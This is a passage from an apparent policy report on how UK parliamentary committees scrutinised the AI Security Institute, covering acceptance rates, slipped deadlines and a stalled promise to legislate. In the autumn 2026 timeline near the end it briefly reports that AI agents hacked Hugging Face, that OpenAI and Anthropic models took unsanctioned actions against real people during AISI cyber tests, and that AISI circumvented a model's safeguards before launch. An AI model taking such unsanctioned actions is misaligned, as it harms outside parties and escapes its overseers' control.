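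Scoring the size of a request also takes judgement. Lords 29, a request for AISI to publish an assessment, looks small but is medium because the assessment did not exist and AISI would have had to do difficult research to write it. Lords 34 is small because AISI had already taken on the work.

### Accepted against expected

The government accepted three of the eleven recommendations (27%), each only in part. This is well below Russell and Benton's 40% acceptance rate, but a fair comparison has to account for the size of the changes requested.

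The adjustment multiplies the number of recommendations of each size by Russell and Benton's acceptance rate for that size. For an invented list of six small, ten medium and four large recommendations, the expected acceptances are:

- 6 small × 0.55 = 3.3
- 10 medium × 0.31 = 3.1
- 4 large × 0.14 = 0.56

The total is 6.96, so a committee with that list can expect about seven acceptances, or 35%.

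The AISI list has five small requests, six medium ones and no large ones. The same calculation gives 2.75 expected acceptances for the small requests and 1.86 for the medium ones, a total of 4.6, or 42% of the eleven. By this estimate, the committees won between one and two fewer acceptances than is usual for such a list.

That shortfall could easily be luck. If government had treated each request as it usually treats requests of that size, it would still have accepted three or fewer about one time in four. Three acceptances out of eleven fit reasonably well with any underlying rate from about 10% to 57%, which is the 95% confidence interval given by the Wilson formula, a method suited to small samples. The underlying rate is the share that government would accept if committees made a great many similar requests.

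The result also depends on which recommendations are counted. A stricter list might leave out the two Lords recommendations that do not name the institute and the one on existential risk, which concerns the institute only in passing. That leaves eight recommendations, four small and four medium, with the same three acceptances. The expected number falls to 3.4, so the shortfall almost disappears. The acceptance rate rises to 38%, but the confidence interval is even wider, from about 14% to 69%, so the result is consistent with a government that accepts anywhere from one recommendation in seven to two in three.

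The interval does not cover uncertainty in how the replies are graded. Using the same five-point scale on the same replies, a generous coder who upgraded Lords 29 and Lords 50 would find five acceptances out of eleven (45%), while a strict coder who gave no credit for work already planned or for an unspecified recruitment promise would find one (9%). Disagreements about the size of a request matter much less, because moving one from medium to small raises the expected number of acceptances by only 0.24.

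The usual rates may not be the right comparison either. Russell and Benton studied Commons committees under Labour governments up to 2010, whereas a Conservative government answered the Lords in 2024 and a Labour one answered the Commons in 2025. Caygill found a similar overall rate across both Houses for 2005 to 2017, which suggests that the average is fairly stable. But neither study measured the rates for bodies that depend on companies' goodwill.

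Two of the three accepted requests asked the institute to continue something it was already doing. All three straightforward requests for information failed, although government usually grants disclosure requests more readily than any other kind, at a rate of 61% in Russell and Benton's study. At that rate, three requests in a row would fail by chance about 6% of the time. The real probability is somewhat higher, because the two Commons requests sought the same undisclosed information and got the same answer.

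### Which developers had let the institute in

The Commons requests for information arose from doubts about whether leading AI developers would keep a promise to work with governments on testing models before release. They had made it at the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In April 2024 the news outlet Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given AISI access to an unreleased model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. When asked in the Commons that month which models AISI would test before release, Donelan did not say.

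The Commons committee could not establish whether the Politico story was true. It wrote that, "if true", the lack of access would undermine the institute's mission. It asked the government to say which models AISI had tested before release, how it had tested them, what it had found, whether developers had made changes as a result, and whether any had declined to. It also asked which models AISI had failed to get access to and why, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give its reasons.

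Naming companies matters because the system is voluntary and AISI has no legal powers, so publicity is almost the only penalty for breaking a promise to it. If AISI keeps refusals confidential, outsiders cannot tell which companies cooperate, which protects the companies that refuse and disadvantages the rest.

The government also has reasonable grounds for caution. Companies might stop cooperating, and competitors could infer that a launch is close if they learned that AISI was testing an unreleased model. But these concerns are strongest for models still in development. Once a company has released a model, the government could say whether AISI had tested it beforehand without revealing anything about the company's plans.

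The government took more than seven months to reply, mainly because of the general election. The committee agreed its report the day after the Prime Minister called the election, and Parliament dissolved two days after publication. Members had foreseen this and addressed much of the report to "the next Government". Labour took office in July, and the Commons then had to re-form its committees under new chairs. The successor committee published the reply under the same title, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), on 10 January 2025, more than five months after the usual two-month deadline.

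By comparison, the government had answered the interim report on 16 November 2023, according to the inquiry's list of publications (UK Parliament, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*). It replied to the Lords on 17 April 2024. Both replies were about two weeks late. An election explains a long delay in the summer of 2024 better than one that lasted into the new year. The new government was ready to discuss AI in Parliament by 21 November, when Lord Vallance, a science minister, answered for it in a debate on the Lords report (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

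The delay should have made disclosure easier. Most models awaiting release in May 2024 would have been public or abandoned by the following January, so the information was less sensitive than when the committee asked for it. The ministers were also new and had no need to defend their predecessors' summit. But according to Whittaker's summary, the government replied that AISI was working with several developers and that many of the details were commercially sensitive and unsuitable for publication. "Many" implies that some details could have been published, so the table records a soft rejection rather than an outright one.

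Wiggin's *Governance of AI* adds that work was continuing on agreements with developers for testing before and after release. This suggests that some agreements were still missing fourteen months after Bletchley, which would lend some support to the committee's original worry. The paper does not show which companies had yet to agree, or whether any had refused outright.

MPs and peers then tried written questions, which ministers usually answer within a couple of weeks. In an October 2025 answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) said that AISI had tested over 30 models since its creation. A much sharper question in January 2026 was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models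 being tested.

Six months later he was more forthcoming. In evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, he named developers, including Google DeepMind, whose recent frontier models AISI could test before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. This was part of what the Commons committee had requested more than two years earlier. A list of companies that cooperate is weak evidence of which companies refused, because a missing company may have turned AISI down or may have had no new model to test.

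It is unclear whether the 2024 recommendation influenced the minister's answer, but his evidence weakens the earlier explanation for secrecy. If he could name cooperating companies in 2026 without driving them away, ministers could probably have done so in January 2025, at least with the companies' agreement.

### Safeguards against capture

The Lords committee thought regulatory capture could happen through lobbying, or because officials lacked technical knowledge and came to rely on a small circle of private experts. It also worried about groupthink, where people with similar backgrounds stop questioning each other's assumptions. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told the committee that large AI companies might use speculative fears about AI to win a government-protected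 cartel.

The firm's warning deserves some skepticism because the firm invests in AI start-ups that would gain from lighter rules. The warning also describes only one form of capture, in which big companies encourage strict safety rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. AISI also faces a different danger because its testing is voluntary. It needs companies to keep giving it access, so it has a reason to be tactful about what it finds, even if nobody lobbies it.

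The committee suggested that the institute's department measure how new policies would affect competition, appoint people to challenge proposals before ministers adopted them, train officials, and publish proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation. Assessing the effects on competition would do little to stop AISI going easy on companies. Regular challenge from outsiders could help prevent both that and policies that harm competition.

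The recommendation on conflicts of interest came from the case of Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had invested extensively in AI businesses. In June 2023 he became chair of the taskforce that later became AISI. DSIT said the steps to address his conflicts of interest would include selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The committee saw no suggestion that his investments had influenced his appointment or later policy, and it praised him for taking public office at a financial cost. But it objected that the department had set no deadline for confirming that the steps were complete and had published too little about them. For future appointments, it wanted a public statement within six months.

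Donelan answered both recommendations in a single paragraph. She agreed that guarding against conflicts of interest was important, and said that everyone joining AISI's research unit had to declare theirs, which the department then handled under its own procedure. Neither the committee nor the public would see the results. She agreed only with the general aim, although a hurried coder could easily record an acceptance because the paragraph began with the words "We agree with the Committee". She did not commit to publishing anything about senior appointees, and the only safeguard against capture she described was asking staff about their financial interests.

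Financial declarations reveal only some conflicts of interest. Someone who owns no shares can still adopt a former employer's outlook, or hesitate to annoy a company whose next model the institute hopes to test.

The Lords committee pursued the point, which committees often fail to do. Stowell (2024) wrote on 2 May that she was "disappointed" that the government had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards, and that these had to go beyond declaring interests. She also put AISI's funding at about £400 million, while the minister had referred to £100 million in the reply. None of the eleven recommendations concerned how the institute spent its money, so the discrepancy fell outside the formal exchange.

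Donelan replied two weeks later, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that the government had brought technical experts in-house without compromising its impartiality, and that AISI had built a team with experience from leading AI companies. This partly answers the committee, because officials with their own experts depend less on lobbyists for technical advice. But recruiting from the companies can also lead an institute to share their outlook. Her first reply alone might have justified a grade of "neither accepted nor rejected". After the second, a soft rejection is fairer, because she had by then received a direct request for stronger safeguards and offered none.

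She also argued that AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Twelve days later the Commons committee published its view that the institute, though not a regulator, had "undeniably played a decisive role" in shaping the UK's approach to regulating AI. Capture would still be a danger, because a body with that much influence could pass on the companies' preferences without writing rules itself.

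Commercial secrecy is a much weaker excuse here than it was for the requests about access. AISI could consult on its draft benchmarks, or invite outside critics to challenge its methods, without revealing what any company had shown it. Ministers could have agreed to most of the Lords' safeguards without developers' permission.

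## Checking whether promises were kept, and how late

An acceptance rate counts a promise as a success as soon as ministers make it. Finding out whether they kept it can take years, and the answer often depends on who checks. The Public Accounts Committee has the best-documented record because the Treasury regularly publishes reports on what departments have done about the committee's recommendations. In those reports, departments eventually declare almost all of the recommendations finished, often long after the date they first gave.

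### How to trace a promise

It helps to write down what would count as done before checking what happened. The committee's wording and the government's often differ. For example, a committee might ask AISI to publish its testing methods, and the minister might agree to "share more about AISI's approach". A single blog post would keep the minister's promise without giving the committee what it wanted. Recording both versions is useful because the department will probably judge itself against the easier one.

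A useful log keeps the original due date and adds each revision, with the reason and the day the department announced it. Replacing the old date with the new one hides the delay. Vague dates need an outer limit, so "spring" might mean the end of May. If a promise has no date, the time taken has to be counted from the day the minister made it.

The hardest part of checking whether a promise was kept is finding evidence other than the department's word. If the promise was a new law, anyone can look for the Act. A promised publication is nearly as easy to check, and the National Audit Office can trace promised money through the accounts. Changes inside an organisation are much harder to confirm, as Russell and Benton found with the Ministry of Defence.

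### What departments said about 524 promises

In December 2010 the House of Commons passed a motion from Margaret Hodge, then chair of the Public Accounts Committee. It called on the government to implement every committee recommendation that departments had accepted. If a department had not done so within a year of accepting, a minister was to explain why to the House. The Treasury published its first progress report in January 2012 and has continued the series, most recently with *Treasury Minutes progress report* (2026) in June.

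According to HM Treasury, if the committee is dissatisfied with what it reads, it will recall the department's accounting officer, the senior official personally responsible for the department's spending. HM Treasury also keeps reporting on old promises. The 22nd report in the series, published after the 2024 election, still had about eight pages on recommendations from the 2017–19 session.

*Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?* (Elston and Zhang, 2022) used these reports to follow all 524 actions that the government had accepted from the committee in the 2010–12 session. Departments accept nearly 90% of this committee's recommendations, compared with about 40% of those from the committees that shadow departments. One likely reason is that the committee asks mostly about how departments manage money and projects, and seldom asks ministers to change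 policy.

By November 2020, departments had reported 93.7% of the 524 actions as implemented. The government had withdrawn its acceptance of 2.7%, later reports or policy changes had overtaken 1.5%, and departments had given no update on another 1.5%. Only one action, on debt collection by the Department for Education, was still in progress.

These are the departments' own reports, and Elston and Zhang lacked the resources to compare what the committee had asked for with what it got. Russell and Benton, who looked for evidence themselves, found that government carried out 84% of the recommendations it fully accepted from other committees. The Public Accounts Committee's persistence may explain some of the difference, and departments' assessing their own progress may explain the rest, but we cannot tell from the two studies how much is due to each.

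The 93.7% figure also doesn't measure speed, since departments had had at least eight years to finish. Measuring lateness requires both a target date and a completion date, which Elston and Zhang could find for only 110 actions, about a fifth of the total. Departments completed around a third of those within six months of the original target, early or late, and two thirds within twelve months. The rest missed the target by more than a year.

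It is hard to say whether the other 414 actions were better or worse. A department that avoids giving precise dates may have something to hide, but some actions may lack a target date because the department finished them quickly.

Departments looked better against their revised targets because they had moved the dates, not because they had finished anything sooner. Measured this way, another 11 actions fell within six months of the target date, which raises the share from about a third to more than two fifths, and no action finished more than two years late.

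Two of the actions that departments closed show that a department can report an action as "implemented" without doing everything it agreed to do. In November 2011 the committee asked the Department of Health to clarify its rules on personal budgets, money that some people receive to arrange their own social care, and to develop a complaints process. The department accepted, then revised its timetable three times, finally setting a target of April 2016. When it declared the action complete, it had dropped the new appeal system and offered only to do more work on appeals by April 2020.

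The other concerned the environment department, Defra. Early in 2012 the committee asked for the information Defra used to evaluate local flood authorities' plans for managing risk. This was a fairly simple request for disclosure, but Defra responded with a vague target, promising to complete an evaluation within three years. It then closed the action early without doing the evaluation and pointed to material that was already public.

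A chart of punctuality would rank Defra's action above one that a department finished properly but three months late. Measured lateness also depends on the starting point. Hodge's motion counted a year from acceptance, while the study counted from target dates that departments set themselves, so a department can always avoid being late by setting a distant enough target.

Departments kept their promises fastest, and were most likely to finish, when the committee asked them to change their internal management, issue guidance or control the public bodies they oversee. Requests for disclosure came in the middle. Research and analysis took longest and had the lowest completion rate, and departments tended to report research as complete before anyone knew the results. That is a bad sign for scrutiny of AISI, whose main work is research. The catastrophe assessment that the Lords committee urgently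 wanted also falls into the research and analysis category.

Elston and Zhang suggest several changes, including fixed reporting dates, precise completion dates and tighter control over revised targets. They also want the Treasury to set rules for when an official may call an action complete, and departments to say which parts of a recommendation they have dropped. The last requirement would have exposed what happened to the social care appeals.

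### Recommendations that government rejects and later adopts

Governments also do things they had earlier refused to do. In 2001 MPs proposed that the Prime Minister should appear before the Liaison Committee. Tony Blair refused, saying that prime ministers by convention did not give evidence to select committees. In April 2002 he offered to appear twice a year, and he first gave evidence that July. His successors have continued the practice, and Burnham gave evidence on AI at one of these sessions in November 2026.

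Anyone who graded the government's reply in 2001 would have recorded a rejection and missed the later reversal, which was one of the biggest changes to select committee scrutiny in a generation. Delayed implementation includes reversals like this as well as ordinary lateness.

Ministers have several reasons to refuse a recommendation and act on it later. Accepting it immediately gives the committee the credit and commits the department before it has found the money. If the minister waits a year, the government can present the idea as its own. Sometimes a new minister disagrees with the old one, or an event makes the refusal embarrassing. Blair was facing complaints that he bypassed Parliament, and volunteering to answer questions was an easy way to respond.

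Early counts make committees look less effective than they are, especially for recent reports. If a researcher checks reports from 2020 and 2025 on the same day, ministers have had five more years to change their minds about the older one. A fair comparison checks each report the same length of time after the government's reply, for instance two years.

By Russell and Benton's figures, government eventually carries out about one in five of the recommendations it softly rejects. It softly rejected three of the eleven recommendations about AISI, so at that rate we would expect it to carry out fewer than one of them. Narayan already partly carried out one in July 2026 by naming cooperative developers, 18 months after the government's refusal.

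The longer the gap, though, the weaker the case that the committee caused the change. There is a fairly good case for crediting MPs with Blair's reversal, because their request was specific and he granted almost exactly what they asked for. The case for crediting the 2024 report with Narayan's disclosure is weaker, because the disclosure also followed later questions from other members.

### The promise to put AISI on a statutory footing

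In its January 2025 reply, the government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. No committee had asked for this, so the promise was not on any list of recommendations to follow up. There is also no departmental equivalent of the Treasury's progress reports, so a committee that wants to track such a promise has to do it alone.

According to Wiggin, the legislation was meant to strengthen AISI's role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers", so an Act that defined AISI's duties and left all testing voluntary would keep the promise. The government may have planned more. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the planned bill would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. But it would be unfair to hold ministers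 to media reports of their plans, so the test here is whether Parliament has passed an Act that sets out AISI's existence, duties or powers.

The reply gave no date for the law. It promised a consultation "shortly", and Burges Salmon reports that the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) pointed to spring 2025. Lawyers also differed on how firm the commitment was. Wiggin took the reply to confirm that legislation would come, while A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the government "intends to bring forward AI legislation" after consulting. The second reading would presumably make the promise easier for ministers to drop.

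At first the government seemed to be keeping its promise. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, had promised in July 2024 to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. The government repeated that pledge in a statement on 3 February 2025, published by UK Parliament, and said the law would also strengthen the institute's role. But the government held no consultation that spring.

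In July an MP asked whether the science secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use, where a business or public service puts them to work. In October a peer asked about giving the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, for the government, described the institute's research and made the same argument about the point of use. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records both exchanges.

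This policy is reasonable for most AI. But the January promise was about the institute that tests the few frontier models, and the policy does not settle what should happen to that institute.

The answers in 2026 were similar. In April an MP asked Narayan about requiring independent safety assessments before companies developed AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He again favoured regulation at the point of use, and said AISI's role was to build evidence for government decisions. On 20 May, according to Westminster Brief, an MP asked how the government would move beyond voluntary commitments. The minister cited existing regulations and new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

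In the Lords on 16 June, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that the company had released them anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or stop such launches. The minister replied that AISI had tested both models before release, Westminster Brief reports. This reply addressed AISI's access to the models, but the peer's question was about what AISI could do if it found a problem.

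Searching Parliament's records for "statutory footing" can turn up results that aren't about the institute. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the speaker who used the phrase wanted to put a set of general AI principles into law.

In October the government started to move on legislation, but for a different purpose. On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that ministers were considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, to protect essential services against AI risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He did not mention a statutory footing for AISI, but said the government had spent recent weeks working with AI companies and US officials to "retain access" to models before release. A Cabinet Office press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), quoted him as saying "We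 will legislate wherever necessary", which is too vague to record as a renewal of the old promise.

A week later the government tabled its amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and more detailed regulations to follow. In an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) sees it as a much bigger step that would create broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. An AI developer could come within the Bill's reach if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

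Smith openly worries that regulation could slow Britain's access to foreign models, so her account of the clause's breadth needs some caution. Her complaint about timing is harder to dismiss, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and she expected Parliament to have only one real chance to examine it. Members had waited 21 months for a law on frontier AI and then had about a week to read a clause on it.

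Powers over companies would not by themselves give AISI a statutory footing. Parliament could let ministers order tests of models used in power stations without changing the institute's status. It could also establish AISI securely in law without giving it power over anyone.

The 2026–27 session had brought Labour's second King's Speech, but on 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. By early December the promise was almost 23 months old, and the date for the consultation had passed about 18 months earlier. Ministers had neither kept the promise nor publicly withdrawn it. Its status is closest to what Elston and Zhang call "no update".

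MPs and peers asked about statutory powers, binding functions and a right to block launches, all of which go further than the government had promised. Ministers could therefore answer by defending their general approach to regulation. They would have found it much harder to deflect if MPs and peers had quoted the January 2025 reply and asked whether it still stood and when a bill would appear.

### The slipped dates on AI in government

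By contrast, someone kept track of the dates for the Public Accounts Committee's recommendations on the use of AI in government. The inquiry followed a National Audit Office report and, according to UK Parliament, covered who was accountable for adopting AI, how departments were paying for it and whether they had the skills. In a letter of 18 May 2026, Emran Mian, then the top official at DSIT, reported on six recommendations, for which Beyond the Vote gives the dates.

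| Recommendation | Original date | Position in May 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1b: measure the cost of outdated technology | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| 1c: track the money for replacing it | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| 3: address the digital skills gap | March 2026 | Complete by 11 May 2026 | About 6 weeks |
| 5: improve how government buys AI | January 2026 | September 2026 | 8 months |
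| 6b: digital leadership in departments | June 2026 | December 2026 | 6 months |
| 6c: digital skills on departmental boards | June 2026 | December 2026 | 6 months |

If the department met all its new dates, it would finish three of the six within six months of the original target and all six within twelve, which would be better than the record for 2010–12. None of the six would count as late against the new dates.

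Three of the original deadlines had passed about four months before the letter. The revisions to 6b and 6c came before the deadline, when the committee could still object, so they deserve more credit than the others.

Mian said 1b was delayed because the department needed time "to put sufficient resource in place", which it had since done. He also pointed to changes in strategy and organisation across government. These reasons are believable, but the department chose the January date itself and could have foreseen that it would need staff. Mian also said the new timelines kept delivery "robust, feasible and aligned" with wider priorities, a reason that could justify almost any delay.

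The letter also shows that some commitments are easier to check than others. For 1b, the department planned to publish a way of measuring what old systems cost to run and what it costs to leave them in place, and anyone will be able to check whether that document exists. On buying AI, a government purchasing system now gave access to 598 suppliers, according to the letter, about 85% of them small or medium-sized firms. That shows activity, but not whether departments are buying AI any better.

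The recommendation on skills was labelled "complete" because the department had sent the committee an update on its reforms and how it would monitor them. That is fair if the committee had asked only for an account of progress. But the same label would apply if the committee wanted departments to have the skilled staff they lacked, even though that work had barely started.

Two months after Mian's letter, the government broke up his department. The committee now has to find out which department inherited each promise before it can ask why that promise is late. The September deadline has passed, and so has the "autumn" one by most definitions, so the Treasury's next progress report should either show 1b, 1c and 5 as finished or give new dates.

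### What a delay costs when the models keep changing

An eight-month delay is ordinary in Elston and Zhang's study, but it can be longer than a generation of frontier AI models. The January 2026 parliamentary question about early access referred to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3, and by October AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon. If AISI had promised in January to change how it tested safeguards and had done so in October, it would have used the old method throughout one generation and the new method from the start of the next.

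How much a delay matters depends on what the committee asked for. A secure legal basis for AISI or a better process for handling conflicts of interest would be almost as useful a year late. A warning about a particular model is useful mainly before its release. Information about past tests loses only some of its value with time. For example, a list of the models that AISI could not examine in 2024 would be of little help in judging whether today's systems are safe, but it would still show which companies had broken their promises.

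A short Act saying what AISI is for, and to whom it reports, would not have needed a forecast of what models could do in 2026. There is a reasonable argument for waiting to legislate, but it concerns which duties to impose on companies. A law written early in 2025 might have concentrated on tests before public release, whereas *Guardrails for growth* also calls for controls on how companies use models internally before they release them. Parliament might have had to rewrite such a law within two years.

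Because the industry moves quickly, committees could tie some deadlines to events instead of dates. They might ask AISI to change a testing method before it examines the next major model from any leading developer, or to report on an incident before the company involved releases a successor. AISI would have to confirm when the event had happened, since the committee might not know that a test was under way. But the department could no longer put off the work until after another generation of models by moving a deadline from January to autumn.

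## Finding influence that recommendation counts miss

Acceptance rates and lists of overdue promises both rely on written recommendations or promises. Committees can also change what government does without recommending anything, for instance when an official fixes a problem because a hearing is coming up. Russell and Benton thought this kind of influence might matter more than accepted recommendations, and they identified seven forms of it from their interviews. The AISI examples below are invented.

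| Form of influence | How it works | What it might look like for AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to debate | A report gives politicians, journalists and campaigners facts and arguments | A peer quotes a committee when arguing for a legal right to test models |
| Providing evidence | An inquiry collects expert evidence that officials lacked | A former employee describes how a company tests its models internally |
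| Spotlighting an issue | An inquiry makes a neglected subject more urgent for ministers | A minister asks for a briefing on AI agents |
| Brokering in disputes | Questions from MPs push departments to settle a disagreement | Two departments agree which of them handles an AI incident |
| Holding people accountable | Ministers, officials and outside bodies have to explain themselves | AISI's director explains why a test went wrong |
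| Exposure | MPs bring a mistake or bad conduct to light | The public learns that a company refused a test |
| Generating fear | Officials take more care because MPs might question them | AISI adds monitoring to a test in case MPs ask about it |

One hearing can do several of these things at once, so adding them up makes little sense. They are more useful as a checklist of places to look for influence.

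### Changes that officials make in advance

Generating fear is the hardest of the seven forms of influence to observe. Political scientists call it anticipated reactions, Carl Friedrich's term from the 1930s for people adjusting a decision because they expect someone to judge it. Civil servants told Russell and Benton that they sometimes considered how a choice would look if they had to defend it to a committee. When they drop a bad decision for this reason, the committee has nothing to criticise and never finds out. A committee that officials take very seriously could therefore have little recorded influence.

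The effect depends on how likely MPs are to ask, how likely they are to recognise a poor answer, and how much the embarrassment would hurt. Suppose AISI's staff think there is a one-in-two chance that MPs will ask about a certain kind of test, and a one-in-five chance that MPs who ask will notice a flaw in it. They would then put the chance of being caught at only one in ten. The chance would be much higher for a delayed hospital, because anyone can see that it hasn't been built. If a committee hired an adviser who understood model testing, it could make AISI more careful without holding more hearings.

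Fear of scrutiny doesn't always improve decisions. Officials may write less down, or spend the week before a hearing preparing answers when they should be improving their tests. AISI might also avoid useful but risky experiments because a failure would be hard to explain to MPs.

### Where the influence comes from

Since committees can compel so little, most of their influence must come from sources other than their formal powers. Hannah White examined what those sources might be in *Select Committees under Scrutiny*, a 2015 study for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Her case studies included the Home Affairs Committee's inquiry into child grooming and the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a special committee of MPs and peers that Parliament set up in 2012 after a scandal over rigged interest rates.

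The Home Affairs Committee questioned senior people from councils and police forces in places where gangs had abused children. Much of the pressure from such a hearing falls on the local organisations, and a count of ministers' replies will miss any change a council makes. Similarly, if an AI company tightened its security because an executive had to explain a failure to MPs, the committee's acceptance rate would not include that effect.

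The banking commission had a clearer effect on the law. In 2012 the government published a draft bill to make banks ring-fence ordinary customers' deposits, or separate them from riskier trading. That December the commission recommended a power to break up any bank that tried to get round the rules, which it called "electrifying" the ring-fence. The draft bill had contained no such power. Two months later the Chancellor, George Osborne, announced that the government would add it, using the commission's term.

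Few committees have the commission's advantages. The public was furious with the banks, and the commission's members included a former chancellor and the incoming Archbishop of Canterbury. A banking bill was also about to go through Parliament, where those members could propose amendments.

### Following a decision step by step

The ring-fence story is a simple example of process tracing. Researchers put the events behind a decision in order, list its possible causes, and test each one by asking what evidence they would expect to find if it were the real cause.

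The political scientist Stephen Van Evera used the term "hoop test" for a test that a possible cause must pass to stay in contention. A committee's report fails such a test if ministers made their decision before anyone knew what the report would recommend. He called evidence that nearly proves a cause a "smoking gun", and a memo advising the minister to adopt paragraph 40 of the report would be an example. Most evidence about committees is weaker than either. Osborne's borrowed word is unusually good evidence because nobody would have expected him to use it without the commission.

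Memos to ministers rarely become public, so researchers depend heavily on interviews. Insiders have reasons to overstate what committees achieve. Members who spent months on a report want to believe that it mattered. Civil servants may think it proper to speak respectfully of Parliament, especially to researchers working with the House's own staff, as Russell and Benton were. People also simplify events in memory, so a report in March comes to look like the cause of a decision in May. Ministers, however, tend to understate committees' influence by claiming ideas as their own.

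An account is more convincing when it goes against the interests of the person giving it, as when a minister admits that a hearing forced a change. Asking an official which decision changed, and what the earlier draft said, gives the researcher something to check, whereas an official asked only whether the committee had influence may say yes out of politeness. Specific questions matter most for claims about anticipated reactions, because the official is describing both a private motive and what would have happened without it.

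### How often committees set the agenda

Agenda-setting means getting government to take up an issue it had not planned to act on. Russell and Benton's figures suggest that committees seldom try to do this, although it is an attractive claim for them to make. Fewer than one in ten reports in their study were agenda-setting, and most inquiries dealt with subjects the government was already considering.

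The government accepted 15 of the 55 recommendations in agenda-setting reports (27%), compared with 41% for most other kinds of report. If the underlying rate were 41%, a result that low would occur by chance less than one time in 30. However, the 55 recommendations may come from only a few reports, so they may not be independent.

Russell and Benton found no significant effect from agenda-setting in their regression, so perhaps these reports did badly because they asked for bigger changes. But the regression covered so few recommendations that it could easily have missed a modest effect.

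The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of agenda-setting. A committee that raises a neglected problem has succeeded if the government starts working on it, even if ministers reject every solution it proposed. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence that committees rarely try to change the agenda, but much weaker evidence that they fail when they try.

### Autumn 2026 as a test

Autumn 2026 is a good period for trying these methods because committees and ministers were both active on AI, and most of their actions have exact dates.

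| Date | In Parliament | In government, AISI and the companies |
|---|---|---|
| July | | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face |
| 4 August | | AISI discloses an incident in its own tests |
| 4 September | The science committee's chair writes to the AI minister | |
| 7 September | | The minister makes a statement about the incidents |
| 22 September | The business committee announces a hearing | |
| 12 October | | The minister gives a speech on AI safety |
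| 13 October | The hearing takes place | |
| 18 November | The committee publishes *Guardrails for growth* | |
| 27 November | | A cyber-attack hits the Department for Work and Pensions |
| 29 November | | AISI writes to the Prime Minister |
| 30 November | The Prime Minister gives evidence to the Liaison Committee | The government publishes AISI's letter |

Onwurah's letter probably did not prompt Narayan's statement, although it came first. She wrote on a Friday, and he made the statement the following Monday without mentioning her letter. He described £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents, along with new cyber guidance and work with the security minister. That is a lot for officials to agree over a weekend. In her letter, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah had asked whether companies' voluntary commitments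 were still sufficient, and Narayan did not answer that in his statement.

Narayan may still have had Parliament in mind. After a summer of incidents, any minister would expect questions from MPs, and making a statement first lets the minister choose what to emphasise. That would be an anticipated reaction to Parliament in general rather than to one letter.

The questions MPs asked in September cannot explain why AISI changed its evaluation protocols, because AISI had announced the change in August. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI disclosed on 4 August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. AISI said this incident had prompted the change.

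AISI may have acted because it expected such questions, since Byrne's committee had asked in July for a meeting. But it had other strong reasons to come forward. The people affected might have gone public themselves, and companies would hesitate to lend their models to a tester that could not contain them.

The October hearing is a better candidate for an anticipated reaction, because ministers had three weeks' notice of it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions on whether testing before release should be mandatory, whether companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, and which safety requirements should apply internationally. The next day, Narayan wrote to Byrne and welcomed the plan for a hearing.

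In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on the eve of the hearing, Narayan (2026) announced that AISI would help to shape technical standards and that the government would publish a first list of priorities that afternoon. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is slightly awkward for the government because those inspectors could enter a factory without the owner's consent, whereas AISI needs a company's permission to test its model.

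The timing suggests that the minister wanted something to announce before his officials faced questions. So does the officials' admission, reported by Byrne, that the government had no settled plan. But Parliament was returning from its autumn break that week, a natural time for ministers to make announcements. The security services were also adding pressure. On the day of the hearing, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, spoke publicly about hostile groups' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons.

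The hearing may therefore have influenced the date of the speech without changing its content. To show that it changed the content, a researcher would need an earlier draft or an official who could say which passage the committee's questions had changed.

### Four principles and ten gaps

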